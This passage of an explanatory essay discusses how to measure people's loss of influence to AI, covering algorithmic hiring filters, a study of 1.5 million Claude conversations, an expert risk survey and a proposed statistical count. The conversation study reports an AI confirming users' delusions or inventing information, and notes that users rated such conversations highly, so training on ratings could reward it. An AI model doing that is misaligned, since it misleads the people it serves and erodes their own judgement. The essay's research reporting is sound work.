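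One remedy is to combine several algorithms into a single one. Hedden and Raghavan show that this can work at least as well as having employers use different algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when employers share one algorithm, but this requires someone to have access to test it. Bommasani and colleagues needed a special agreement with pymetrics for their study, which was the first to follow real applicants across many employers.

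### What a million and a half conversations reveal

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments track measures such as AI's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Under the last measure, the invented firm's hire would count as a human decision because the manager made it.

The largest direct study of people's reliance on AI, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

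The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make judgements that reflect their values, or act on those values. Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's values, they mainly measured its potential to disempower the user, which Claude rated as none, mild, moderate or severe.

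| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

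Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it could also have happened because different people were giving feedback or because users had come to trust AI more.

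Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour without meaning to. The higher ratings also make user satisfaction a poor warning sign, though some users may have wanted to be told what to do.

The ratings are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of the cases the researchers checked, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error could mean rating a moderate case as severe. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and didn't tell Claude, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

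The study's main limitation for assessing AI filters is that it covers only people who chose to talk to an AI assistant. The 940 rejected applicants never talked to the firm's filter, so a study like this would miss them however carefully it rated the conversations.

### Expert opinion and figures on AI use

Surveys of experts cover more kinds of harm but measure only what experts believe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers, a process called the Delphi method.

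Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks but not one of the five that experts rated most severe. Two of those five, centralisation of power and competition between AI developers or states, are closely related to it. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continue. Even with practical safeguards, they gave all 24 risks, including loss of agency, more than a 5% chance each of causing catastrophe.

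"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A single survey also can't show a trend, and this scale suits sudden disasters better than a slow loss of influence, which could advance far in five years without causing a death or a measurable financial loss.

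Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants. The estimate doesn't distinguish employers whose software sorts applications but leaves them all visible from employers whose software removes most of them. It also has little room to rise, and it would stay the same if every employer already counted doubled the number of applications it removed unread.

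Surveys that ask workers how often they use AI have a similar problem. A recruiter who uses AI every day to correct the spelling in an email would count as a heavier user than one who uses it once a month to filter 1,000 applications. Some workers may also not know that software removed options before they started.

### The missing count

No published series appears to record how many consequential decisions pass through an AI filter before a person sees the options. Public registers such as the EU's database of AI systems and Canada's published impact assessments won't fill this gap, because they list systems, and a single system might handle ten decisions a year or ten million.

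A national statistics office could collect the figure by sampling recent decisions, such as hires, loans and benefit awards. For each one, it would ask how many options entered and left each stage, whether AI removed any, and whether a person could have retrieved them. An assessor asks the same questions when mapping a single process. The office should sample decisions rather than organisations, because one large employer may make more hires than a thousand small ones.

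The sample does not need to be large. With 400 decisions chosen at random, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% between two years, with the usual 80% power, would take about 290 decisions in each year. Getting accurate answers would be harder, since the manager who made the decision may not know about the filter. The office would have to check some answers against software logs.

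It should also ask which model each filter used, to measure how much organisations rely on the same models. A simple measure is the chance that two filtered decisions, picked at random, went through the same model. To calculate it, the office squares each model's share of the decisions and adds up the results. If ten models each handle 10% of decisions, the chance is 10%. If one model handles 60% and four others handle 10% each, it is 40%. The office would have to decide whether two products built on the same language model count as one model.

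A rise in either figure would not prove that people had lost influence, so the survey should also record what each filter replaced. This is easiest to learn soon after the change, while the people who used to do the work are still there to describe it.
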